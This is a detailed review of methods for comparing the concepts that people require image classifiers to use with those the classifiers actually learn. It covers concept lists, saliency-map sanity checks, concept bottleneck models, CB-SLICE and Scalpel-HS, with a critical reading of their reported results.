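There is some evidence that models with more human-like reasons also perform better. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) divided 300 photographs into 50 segments each. Five workers per photograph saw the correct label and selected, in order of importance, the segments that helped them identify the object. The researchers compared these choices with the segments that mattered most to three neural networks. On easy images, people had selected nearly 90% of the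 top five segments for the two more accurate networks, but only about 40% for the least accurate one. But three networks are too few to establish a general rule, and they differed in many other ways.

People also disagree about what matters. In the same study, the workers' rankings overlapped by 0.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers consider high. Agreement can be much lower, even on plain facts. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, asked at least five people whether a property was true of a thing, for 10,545 pairs such as "alligator" and "has ears". They disagreed on about 40% of the pairs. Whether a model *should use* a property is a harder question. Two workers may disagree only because one is thinking of what is typical and the other of what is sufficient, and a majority vote would hide that difference.

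A more serious problem is that people leave things out. Suresh and colleagues also asked 50 people to list the properties of everyday things. In a random sample of about 8,200 of the listed properties, each thing had about 20 on average. Language models then checked every property in the sample against every thing, which raised the average to about 700. Some of the additions are probably wrong, but many are properties that people accept when asked but would not think to mention. For instance, most people list long necks for giraffes and swans, and agree on reflection that ducks and cellos have them too.

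The unlisted properties seem to influence people's judgements. The researchers selected 1,424 comparisons for which the short and long lists gave opposite answers, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. In 86% of these comparisons, most participants agreed with the long lists.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with pictures. They revealed each photograph to new workers one segment at a time and counted how many photographs the workers recognised within the first five segments. Workers recognised 33 photographs when the segments appeared in the order that people had chosen, 62 with one network's order, and 21 and 16 with the orders from the other two networks. People had concentrated on the object, while the best network's order also included useful surroundings. For a kimono, people chose the garment, and the networks also selected the wearers' faces and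 hands.

The researchers suggest that people may use more context than they realize. Alternatively, the workers might have chosen differently if they had known that the segments were meant to help someone guess.

Omissions from the list can do lasting damage when a model depends on it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those alone. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested such models in *Measuring What Matters*, using pictures of two types of imaginary robots that differ in their body parts according to a known rule. One relevant feature was whether the feet were pointed or flat.

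The researchers simulated annotators who had seen only six of the ten foot shapes and had listed each as a separate concept. The other four shapes appeared on 40% of the test robots. Even after the researchers corrected every concept on the list, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With the general concept that the rule used, it classified 91% of these robots and 93% of the rest correctly. Similarly, a list with "gas oven" and "electric oven" would not cover a wood-fired oven, while "oven" would cover all three.

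People may also reject valid evidence. In the robot task, having knees was evidence against one of the two types. An engineer might reasonably forbid the model to use knees in this way, since both types can have them and the model could detect them no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues imposed such a ban, accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so the restricted model would have passed a routine check, and its predictions on new robots even improved. But the ban made human corrections less useful. Correcting all the concepts added about eight points to the accuracy of the unrestricted model but only one or two to that of the restricted model, which could not use correct information about knees.

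Real photographs make it harder to decide which evidence is valid. In *Perspective*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had people judge 10,000 images from 23 classes and found 1,925 that were atypical of their class. They developed 20 codes for the reasons. In a sample of 220 atypical images, the most common reason was that the object appeared in an unusual context (60%). Human judgments of typicality helped to predict errors. The researchers trained three networks, which correctly classified 56–64% of the typical images and 23–43% of the atypical ones.

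Even on typical images, a network could rely on the wrong features. One network recognised canoes by the water around them, and it also labelled a surfer "canoe". Another picture showed a small helicopter against smoke. People had marked it as atypical of "firefighter" because it showed neither a firefighter nor a fire engine, but the network used the smoke to label it correctly. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues suggest that people might revise such judgements after seeing what the network used.

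Smoke may be no better as evidence than water. Both often accompany the thing named in the label, and the researchers give another example involving smoke in which the network wrongly answered "firefighter". It would be arbitrary to accept smoke because it worked once, or to reject it because nobody had listed it. A better test, as with the tabbies and the cages, would use photographs of smoke without firefighters and of firefighters without smoke. People would then still have to decide whether they could tolerate the resulting errors.

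### Concept lists written by language models

Collecting requirements from people is slow, so many researchers who build concept bottleneck models now ask a language model for the list. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, includes an instruction to list "the things most commonly seen around" a class. This asks for typical concepts, so an answer for "kitchen" could include both an oven and a person cooking without indicating whether either is enough to identify a kitchen or whether the classifier may use it. The paper filters out near-synonyms and concepts longer than 30 characters, but this does not supply the missing information.

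Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) warn in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that invalid concepts can survive filtering. They also found that when experts supplied the list and a model only judged which concepts each image contained, its judgements could differ considerably from the experts'. A classifier trained on those judgements could still reach the right labels. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes measuring the uncertainty of such machine-made judgements and accounting for it in training.

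Accuracy is a poor way to decide whose list of concepts is right. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on recognizing hate speech, experts and a language model each listed adjectives to serve as concepts. The model's list contained only 23.8% of the experts' adjectives, even when synonyms counted as matches. Yet classifiers built on it scored just 0.3% and 1.9% lower on two datasets than those built on the experts' list. These scores could mean that the model found good alternatives, or that the classifiers could manage with almost any reasonable list.

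*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares concept lists from language models with general vocabularies not written for the task. The general vocabularies scored 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with four image models. The paper attributes this to spurious and invented associations in the language models' lists. The higher scores do not show that a model should know the concepts in a general vocabulary, since that vocabulary was not written as a list of requirements either.

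Correcting the concepts is a more revealing test. If a classifier uses the concepts on its list, its accuracy should improve when someone replaces its guesses about them with the true values. Skirzyński and colleagues tried this with a standard concept bottleneck model on the robot task. Correcting all the concepts raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% when they came from the true rule, but lowered it from 72.7% to 64.1% when they came from a language model. The classifier had been using extra information about the image hidden in its concept scores, such as the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 for the same concept. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy by a similar amount, although it changed none of the yes-or-no answers about the concepts.

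Language models may be more useful for checking lists than for writing them. Suresh and colleagues collected every property from people and asked the models only where else each one applied, because a model writing its own list may include things that are false or that ordinary people do not know. On pairs where all the human judges had agreed, the models were good at telling true properties from false ones. People could use the same procedure to find concepts they had forgotten to list for a kitchen, but they would still have to choose which concepts a classifier may use.

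## What a model has learned: finding the concepts it uses

People can say that a model should use ovens to recognise kitchens, but a network outputs answers without reasons. Researchers have to infer what it has learned from its internal numbers or from how its predictions change when its input changes.

### Present, readable or used

Saying that a model "knows about" the oven in a photograph of a kitchen can mean three things. It can mean only that the photograph shows an oven. It can mean that the oven is readable, so that someone could tell from the numbers inside the network whether there is one. Or it can mean that the model uses the oven, so that its prediction would change if the oven did. A concept is learned only if the model uses it.

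To find out whether the presence of an oven can be read from a network's internal numbers, researchers can feed the network photographs with and without ovens and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from those numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. For example, suppose the internal state has two numbers, one that rises when there is an oven and one that rises when there are chairs, and the network computes its label from the chair number alone. Ovens can be read perfectly from this state, even though the oven number has no effect on the label.

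*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called TCAV, which uses 50 to 150 example images to find the direction in which a model's internal state moves when a concept appears. It then measures how much the prediction changes if the state moves slightly in that direction.

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses an object is to change that object in the image and see how the prediction changes. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) describes such a test for classifiers that read mammograms. The researchers fill in a lesion from the surrounding tissue and record how far the classifier's score drops. Because any edit might lower the score, they subtract the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. For example, if painting over an oven lowered the score for "kitchen" by 0.30, and painting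 over oven-shaped patches of wall lowered it by 0.05 on average, the model's reliance on the oven would be 0.25.

An edit like this tests one concept at a time, and someone has to think of the concept first. Saliency maps are popular because they seem to highlight the relevant parts of a picture without anyone having to guess.

### Saliency maps and the REALLY-KNOWS task

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. Let S(x) be a network's score for a label on the image x. For each pixel, the map E(x) = ∂S/∂x shows how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. For a toy model with two pixels and the score S = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the map is 3 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second, so the first looks much brighter.

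Maps of real networks tend to be speckled, with many irrelevant pixels marked. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the maps of N copies of the image, each with a different random disturbance gᵢ:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ)

The result is still a set of pixels that someone has to translate into concepts. In the REALLY-KNOWS task of Sharifi Noorian and colleagues, online workers do this for SmoothGrad maps. They draw boxes around the objects that the map shows in warm colours, name each object, add attributes such as its colour, and state how the objects relate to each other. After listing all the highlighted objects and relations, they rate each one's relevance, as in the SHOULD-KNOW task. For one photograph of a kitchen that a model had labelled "conference room", the map highlighted a chair and the ceiling but not the microwave, oven, counter or sink.

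The ratings record whether a person thinks that a ceiling *should* help to identify a kitchen, not how strongly the model relied on it. A low rating for a highlighted object suggests that it may be a spurious concept. The task's only information about the model comes from the map, so if the map were wrong, even careful workers would produce an inaccurate list.

### From highlighted pixels to statistics

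The REALLY-KNOWS task builds on the earlier method of Balayn and colleagues, which combines many annotated maps into statements about the model as a whole. Annotators draw boxes around the areas each map highlights and give each box a type and attributes, such as "hair" with "black" and "short". A program corrects the spelling and merges words with similar meanings. It then builds a table with one row per image and one column per concept. A cell contains 1 if an annotator found that concept in a highlighted area of that image, and 0 otherwise. "Hair", "short" and "short hair" have separate columns, so a user can ask which one matters. The method also adds columns for the absence of a concept and for pairs of concepts.

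A chi-squared test checks whether each column is associated with the predicted label, and Cramér's V measures the strength of that association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Suppose a model labels 150 pedestrians "female" and 150 "male", and its maps highlight long hair on 90 of those labeled "female" and 15 of those labeled "male". V is then about 0.52. The method can also use decision trees to search for longer combinations, but the trees tended to fit noise, since one table had 78 concepts and only 300 images.

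Balayn and colleagues tested the method on models that they had tried to bias. They stamped a date on every picture of a woman and a date with a time on every picture of a man, and the method ranked "hour" and "minute" first, with V at 0.93. When the stamps differed only in colour, "yellow year" came first at 0.96. In a harder version, women had white dates or yellow dates with times, while men had yellow dates or white dates with times, so neither colour nor format alone was enough to tell them apart. The method still ranked a correct combination, "yellow hour", first, at 0.6. It also picked up a few irrelevant concepts, such as coats, that were next to the stamps, but these always scored below 0.2.

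Biases involving ordinary backgrounds were harder to separate. The researchers trained one model further on photographs of sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish), and expected it to rely on the backgrounds. "Grass" and "trees" appeared among the main concepts only for this model, but "water" scored 0.7 for it and 0.6 for the version without the extra training.

In these tests the researchers annotated the maps themselves, knowing what they had planted. They later gave maps from the fish task to crowd workers. Only 48% of the concepts found with the workers' annotations matched the researchers' own, and the workers' annotations recovered 61% of the researchers' concepts. Differences in vocabulary caused part of the gap. Workers wrote "soup" where the researchers had "sauce", and the program grouped lobster antennae with network equipment. The main biases, such as water around sharks,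 still appeared in the workers' results.

A more serious weakness is that nobody confirmed that the models used the planted stamps. Balayn and colleagues took near-perfect accuracy on the training images as a sign that they did, and Sharifi Noorian and colleagues looked for a similar sign. But a network can also reach such accuracy by memorising its training images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) shuffled the training labels at random, so the networks could only memorise them, and the networks still got more than 95% of their training images right.

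### Do the maps reflect the model?

Adebayo and colleagues trained those networks to test saliency maps. A network that has memorised shuffled labels has not learned what a bird looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network. The researchers also replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using any model. The plain gradient passed both tests, and SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially after training on shuffled labels.

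Balayn et al. and Sharifi Noorian et al. chose SmoothGrad partly because it is sensitive to a network's weights. That is a minimum requirement, and later evidence that SmoothGrad meets it is mixed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as passing, but adds that its map becomes a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise when the weights are random. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on recognising crop diseases, SmoothGrad partly failed a test on only 40 images. After the final classifier and the block of layers before it were randomised, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for another method, Grad-CAM.

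Failing the check is also inconclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, even Guided Backpropagation passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites another problem, that two maps can remain similar after randomisation because a random network preserves some of the input's structure.

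A stronger test compares a model known to use a concept with one known not to. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such pairs. For one, they added a hospital tag to the X-rays of all children before puberty and trained a model to estimate age groups. They then added the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other groups and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty group. They considered a model reliant on the tag if more than 85% moved, and free of it if fewer than 10% did. They compared each model's SmoothGrad maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical.

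| Task | Similarity to the ideal map, model that uses the tag | Similarity to the ideal map, model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The maps marked the tag almost as clearly when the model didn't use it as when it did. The difference was clearly larger than the margin of error only for hand X-rays. When the spurious signal was a blurred background instead of a tag, all the methods did poorly at revealing it.

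The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a model that relied on a spurious signal, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, even among people who had been told what signals to look for. Only people who had been told this and used TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding from a different measure that some explanations may reveal spurious signals nobody knew to look for.

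Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked what determines which parts of an image a map highlights. They trained one set of models on photographs in which 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, a second set with the watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and a third without watermarks. The first set clearly used the watermark, since its score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. Yet with all five map methods tested, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in every set of models.

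Across the first two sets, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61–70% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2–3%. The third set is a less clean comparison because watermarks affected those models' predictions, slightly lowering their accuracy. The methods did not include SmoothGrad, but the result fits what Adebayo and colleagues found for it with hospital tags.

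It also means that recovering the planted date stamps proves less. Only the pictures of men had a time on them, so a map that highlights all lettering, whatever the model does, would put "hour" in the rows for men and nowhere else. If the model labelled those pictures correctly, the association would be nearly perfect. An edge detector might therefore have passed the test. To rule this out, Balayn and colleagues would have needed a model that labelled the stamped pictures correctly without using the stamps.

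Some related methods have done better with a control of this kind. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a search for concepts that recur in explanations of sound recordings. The search clearly identified three of the four planted shortcuts that models had learned. It described the fourth, wind, as a continuous sound, and it reported no shortcuts for models that had learned none.

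### What an unhighlighted oven means

If the oven is dark on the saliency map of a mislabelled kitchen, slight changes to the oven's pixels affect the score less than slight changes to brighter areas. This is some evidence that the oven did not contribute to the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model does not use ovens to recognise kitchens.

In both methods the map explains the label that the model predicted, here "conference room". The oven may have raised the score for "kitchen", but not by enough to change the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the label the signal belongs to, which here is "kitchen". The colours are also relative, so an oven with a third of the chair's influence can appear in a cold colour beside it. Workers may overlook an object even if the map highlights it, since few annotators in Balayn's crowd experiment covered all the highlighted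 areas.

When the model correctly labels a kitchen, the oven can stay dark in a gradient map because the image contains more than enough evidence. Suppose the score for "kitchen" reaches its maximum as soon as either an oven or a fridge is visible. If both are in the picture, fading one slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero for both. Even painting over the whole oven would leave the score unchanged, because the fridge is enough. Only removing both would show that the model uses them.

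A map also cannot highlight something that is not in the photograph. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to rely on a red patch as a sign of sheep. The model then labelled a sheep without the patch "cow", and a map of that photograph could not show the missing patch. The researchers found the patch by tracing the error to the training images that had influenced it most. Similarly, if a model mislabels a kitchen because the photograph has no oven, a map cannot show the cause.

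A highlighted oven is ambiguous too, since it may just have sharp, shiny edges. Fitting the oven neatly doesn't make a map more trustworthy. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can mark the right object even when the model relies on the object's surroundings. A map is best used to suggest which edits to try. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) does this by intervening on the regions that its maps mark and measuring whether the trained model's performance changes.

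### Concept bottleneck models

Such experiments are much easier with a concept bottleneck model, because anyone can overwrite the concept scores it uses to compute its label. Its encoder produces these scores, each between 0 and 1, and its label predictor turns them into a label. Engineers can train the encoder before the predictor or train both together. Either way, they need training images labelled with both concepts and classes.

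An intervention overwrites a concept's score and recomputes the label. Suppose the encoder detects chairs but no oven, and the label is "conference room". If changing the oven score from "no" to "yes" changes the label to "kitchen", correcting that one concept would have prevented the error.

However, an intervention tests only the label predictor. The encoder may give a high "oven" score whenever it detects a tiled wall. Changing the score then shows that the label predictor uses it, but not that the score depends on ovens being in the photograph. Testing that would still require editing the photograph.

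### CB-SLICE

*CB-SLICE* uses interventions to find and describe error slices. It starts from the validation images that a bottleneck model has misclassified and looks for the concepts that affect their labels most. For concept i it computes an expected change in the prediction:

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with concept i set to 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with concept i set to 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the encoder's probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the original set of label probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ. Suppose the encoder gives an oven a probability of 0.2. The label predictor receives only yes-or-no answers, so it receives "no" and gives "kitchen" 0.2 and "conference room" 0.8. Setting the oven to "yes" reverses these figures, which gives a divergence of 0.83. Setting it to "no" changes nothing, so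 the score is 0.2 × 0.83, or about 0.17.

The method averages these scores over the misclassified images of each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. The weighting is a drawback for studying confident errors, because concepts that the encoder misses very confidently score low, even if correcting them would reverse the label. For example, if the encoder had given the oven a probability of 0.01, the same intervention would have counted for only 0.008.

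The next step sorts the misclassified images into clusters. To spread out the scores near 0 and 1, the method converts each concept probability into a logit, ln(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)), which is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 2.2 for 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, a model that treats the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds and gives each image a probability of belonging to each cloud. Two extra terms in the training objective favor clusters whose images share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. A good cluster might contain images of kitchens that all have an oven, but in which the encoder detected none.

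To describe a cluster, the method intervenes again, this time measuring how much changing a concept would alter an image's membership of the cluster. The concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or incorrectly predicted. These keywords distinguish the cluster, but they are not necessarily the concepts that most influence the label.

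Because there may be many clusters, the researchers rank them by a slice informativeness score:

SI = ρ · ½ · (MC + (1 + SC) / 2)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MC, misprediction coherence | Agreement on the wrong label: 1 if all members received the same one, 0 if their labels are spread evenly over all classes |
| SC, semantic compactness | Average cosine similarity between the members' concept logits and the cluster's centre |
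| ρ = 1 − e^(−N/τ) | A penalty for small clusters, where N is the effective number of members and τ sets how harsh the penalty is |

A cluster with N = 20, τ = 10 and SC = 0.8 scores 0.82 if all its members received the same wrong label, and 0.61 if they are split evenly between two of four possible labels. The score is higher for clusters that are easy to summarise. Because it is computed only from errors, it does not include an error rate, so a high score does not show that the model fails unusually often on inputs that match the keywords.

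The researchers tested the method on four datasets with known failure groups, such as landbirds photographed over water. For each group, they took the cluster that matched it best. Precision@10 is the share of that cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the group, and purity is the same share for the whole cluster. The table shows results for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together, alongside the best score among five other methods.

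| Dataset and known failure groups | Precision@10, CB-SLICE | Precision@10, best other | Purity, CB-SLICE | Purity, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| MNIST-Sum: the digits 1 and 1 when not red, 2 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

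Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. CB-SLICE produced between 8 and 15 clusters on these models, while Domino and GEORGE, two of the stronger competitors, produced between 4 and 7. More clusters give more chances of a close match, and smaller clusters are more likely to be pure. CB-SLICE also sorts only errors, where the failure groups are far more common than in the whole dataset. Judging by the accuracy figures for Waterbirds, the model made about 95 errors, nearly half of them from the two known groups. Random clusters of errors would have an average purity of about 0.24 by this measure, so CB-SLICE's 0.76 is still a real improvement.

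The keywords sometimes point to a cause that the failure group's name leaves out. The model labelled about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone does not explain the errors. In one cluster of misclassified landbirds, the encoder had misidentified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of birds described that way in the dataset were waterbirds. In another dataset, where the task was to add two digits, the encoder mistook the right-hand digit, a 3, for a 2.

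In other clusters, the encoder got all the keyword concepts right, but the label was still wrong. Only a tenth of the pairs of ones in the training data were not red. The model recognised both digits in these non-red pairs but gave the wrong sum, apparently because the label predictor had been trained on too few of them. This contradicts the starting assumption in *CB-SLICE* that systematic errors must come from mistaken concepts. It is also a practical example of concepts that can be read from a model but that the model doesn't use properly.

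The method needs a bottleneck model and concept labels, and its keywords can come only from the list of labelled concepts. It misses information that reaches the label by another route, such as the extra information hidden in the concept scores for Skirzyński's robots. To reduce this leakage, the label predictors in the CB-SLICE tests received only yes-or-no answers. Even so, when the encoder and label predictor are trained together, the encoder could learn to output "yes" for a rarely needed concept whenever it detects a watermark, which would make the keyword misleading.

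A bottleneck model trained on the same data as an ordinary network may fail in different places, so it may be a poor substitute for engineers who want to understand the ordinary network. On landbirds over water, the two were about equally accurate, at 83% for the ordinary network and 81% for the jointly trained bottleneck. On cats outdoors, accuracy was 68% for the ordinary network and 38% for the bottleneck, and on dogs indoors it was 76% and 42%. The ordinary network labelled 96% of blond men correctly and the bottleneck 70%, so an explanation of the bottleneck's errors on blond men would be of little use to someone running the ordinary network.

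## Comparing required concepts with learned ones

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues designed Scalpel-HS to compare two lists for the same photograph: the concepts people say a model should use, and the concepts it appears to have used. In the diagram that introduces the method, the required list for one kitchen contains an oven, a fridge and a counter. The learned list contains a counter, glass and a door. Every concept then belongs to one of four groups:

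| | The model uses it | The model does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **People require it** | Matched: counter | Missing: oven, fridge |
| **People do not require it** | Possibly spurious: glass, door | Irrelevant: a curtain, for example |

A concept is missing if it is required but the classifier has not learned it, and possibly spurious if the classifier has learned it but it is not required.

The word "possibly" is needed because people may accept a concept as evidence without requiring it. The SHOULD-KNOW task ends with a minimal set, which leaves out plenty of good evidence. If the model had used a dishwasher, hardly anyone would object, yet the dishwasher would be in L but not in R. The relevance ratings from the REALLY-KNOWS task help distinguish such concepts from irrelevant ones, since workers would rate a dishwasher highly and a door poorly. A missing concept is not necessarily a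 fault either, since a model can recognise a kitchen by its stove and counter without using the fridge.

*Shared Interest* (2021) measures such differences by area instead of by concept name. It compares the part of an image that people marked as important with the part that a saliency map shows the model used, and it combines several measures of overlap. Ground truth coverage is the share of the human-marked area that the map also highlights, and saliency coverage is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the human-marked one. If people mark 1,000 pixels and the map highlights 400, of which 300 overlap, ground truth coverage is 30% and saliency coverage is 75%. In this case, the model mostly used the right object, but only a small part of it.

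### Signed triples

Scalpel-HS writes each difference between the lists as a triple, consisting of the true class, a concept with a sign, and the predicted class:

- (Kitchen, −oven, Conference Room) means that the model labelled a kitchen "conference room" because it missed the oven.
- (Conference Room, +sofa, Living Room) means that the model labelled a conference room "living room" because it relied on a sofa.

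Sharifi Noorian and colleagues call an error with a minus sign a false negative, because the model failed to give the label "kitchen", and an error with a plus sign a false positive, because the model wrongly gave the label "living room". However, every wrong label is both. A kitchen labelled "conference room" is a false negative for kitchens and a false positive for conference rooms. The sign therefore depends on which explanation someone has chosen, not on the kind of error.

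One error can also produce several triples. The kitchen that the model labelled "conference room" produces six, four with a minus sign (microwave, oven, counter and sink) and two with a plus sign (chair and ceiling). Any one of them, or a combination, could describe the cause of the error, and the comparison does not rank them.

A triple does not include an error rate, so it does not yet fully describe a failure region. It is also hard to use as a warning. A sofa in a photograph labelled "living room" is weak evidence of an error, because most correctly labelled living rooms have one too. The triple is more useful to an engineer, who could look for photographs of conference rooms with sofas and add them to the training data.

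### Choosing photographs for people to annotate

Both human tasks are slow, so Scalpel-HS has people do them for only a few representative photographs and extends the results to similar ones. To measure similarity, it turns each photograph's scene graph into a vector, a list of numbers.

Each object in the graph starts with two vectors. V comes from an object detector and represents what the object looks like. E represents the meaning of the object's name, with similar words receiving similar vectors. A relation between two objects also has both, with V covering the area around the pair. The method merges them:

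Z = tanh(W₁ᵀV + W₂ᵀE)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. A graph neural network then adjusts each vector according to its neighbours in the scene graph, so a sink next to an oven gets a different vector from a sink next to a mirror. Finally, the method pools these vectors into one vector f for the whole photograph. It needs no class labels for training, because it trains the network to make the vector for a photograph agree with the vectors for its parts.

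None of this involves the classifier under examination. The vectors represent what a photograph shows, and two photographs with similar vectors may still affect the classifier differently.

The next step chooses the representatives. The distance between two photographs is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. With a budget of B photographs, the method looks for the choice that minimises

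Σᵢ Σⱼ dist(fᵢ, fⱼ) · Xᵢⱼ

subject to three conditions:

- Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ = 1 for every photograph i
- Xᵢⱼ ≤ Yⱼ
- Σⱼ Yⱼ = B

Yⱼ is 1 if photograph j is a representative and 0 otherwise. Xᵢⱼ is 1 if photograph i belongs to the group around j. The conditions put every photograph in exactly one group, allow only representatives to have groups, and fix the number of representatives at B. This is the p-median problem.

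Suppose there are three kitchens, A, B and C, and two bathrooms, and the budget is two. B is 0.1 away from both A and C, which are 0.2 apart. The bathrooms are 0.1 apart and far from the kitchens. Choosing B and either bathroom gives a total distance of 0.3, while choosing A and a bathroom gives 0.4, so the method would select B for people to annotate.

With thousands of photographs, there are too many possible sets of representatives to check them all, so Sharifi Noorian and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random sets and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones, but it is not guaranteed to find the best set. The published pseudocode also assigns weights to concepts, but the paper does not explain where they come from.

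Each of these groups has only a representative photograph, not a readable rule like the groups in Lakkaraju's partitioning. The descriptions come later, from the human tasks.

### From one photograph to its neighbours

After workers complete both tasks, Scalpel-HS compares the two lists for each representative and produces the triples. It then treats the other photographs in the same group as sharing the representative's missing or spurious concepts, and flags the photographs for which the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. The paper does not give the threshold's value.

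Suppose a group contains 11 photographs, and its representative is a kitchen that the classifier mislabelled after apparently missing the oven. If the classifier is confident about eight of the other ten, the method flags all eight. As the paper describes this step, nobody checks whether those eight contain an oven.

### Nine planted errors

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues tested the method on nine kinds of indoor scene: bathrooms, bedrooms, conference rooms, dining rooms, dorm rooms, hospital rooms, kindergartens, kitchens and living rooms. They trained two standard image networks, ResNet and DenseNet, on 60,000 photographs from the Places collection. They then tested the networks on other photographs from Places and on about 3,200 from a separate collection, MIT67. Workers annotated 300 photographs from each collection.

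The paper gives the size of the Places test set as 1,000 photographs, but this cannot be right, because the results include 1,543 planted errors in that set. The paper also says that 300 photographs were 3% of the set, which implies a total of about 10,000.

The researchers planted nine errors by removing photographs from the training data, so they would know the right answers in advance. For the three errors with a plus sign, they removed a concept from every class except one. For example, they left people only in the kindergarten photographs, so a network would learn to treat any person as a sign of a kindergarten. For the six errors with a minus sign, they removed a concept from only one class. For example, no training photograph of a kitchen showed an oven.

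Two of the planted plus signs involve concepts that people would normally require. A bed is good evidence for a bedroom, and a conference room usually has chairs. The network's fault is treating a bed as sufficient, although dorm rooms and hospital rooms have beds too. A concept can therefore be required for the predicted class and still be the supposed cause of an error.

### How many errors it found

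The researchers compared Scalpel-HS with five other ways of finding confident errors. The strongest of these was the grouping method of Lakkaraju and colleagues. The table gives precision, recall and F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Errors, network and photographs | Precision, recall, F1: Lakkaraju | Precision, recall, F1: Scalpel-HS | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
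| False positives, ResNet, Places | 0.63, 0.38, 0.47 | 0.86, 0.52, 0.65 | 37% |
| False positives, ResNet, MIT67 | 0.76, 0.38, 0.51 | 0.92, 0.47, 0.62 | 21% |
| False positives, DenseNet, Places | 0.62, 0.39, 0.48 | 0.87, 0.72, 0.79 | 64% |
| False positives, DenseNet, MIT67 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.40 | 0.77, 0.52, 0.62 | 54% |
| False negatives, ResNet, Places | 0.55, 0.63, 0.59 | 0.71, 0.53, 0.60 | 3% |
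| False negatives, ResNet, MIT67 | 0.48, 0.38, 0.42 | 0.65, 0.44, 0.52 | 24% |
| False negatives, DenseNet, Places | 0.55, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.68, 0.62 | 5% |
| False negatives, DenseNet, MIT67 | 0.46, 0.27, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.36, 0.48 | 41% |

Scalpel-HS had the highest F1 in all eight settings, with an average gain of 31% over Lakkaraju's method. The gain was much larger for false positives (44%) than for false negatives (18%). On Places, the two methods scored almost the same on false negatives.

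The paper's claim that Scalpel-HS was best on every metric is wrong in two cases. For false negatives with ResNet on Places, Lakkaraju's method had higher recall. Precision divided by recall equals the total number of errors divided by the number of photographs flagged, which implies that Lakkaraju's method flagged about 56% more photographs here. It therefore found more errors but also raised more false alarms. For false negatives with ResNet on MIT67, a method that flags photographs unlike the training data had slightly higher precision (0.663 against 0.653). The 0.663 may be a copying mistake, because the same precision, recall and F1 also appear for that method's false positives with DenseNet.

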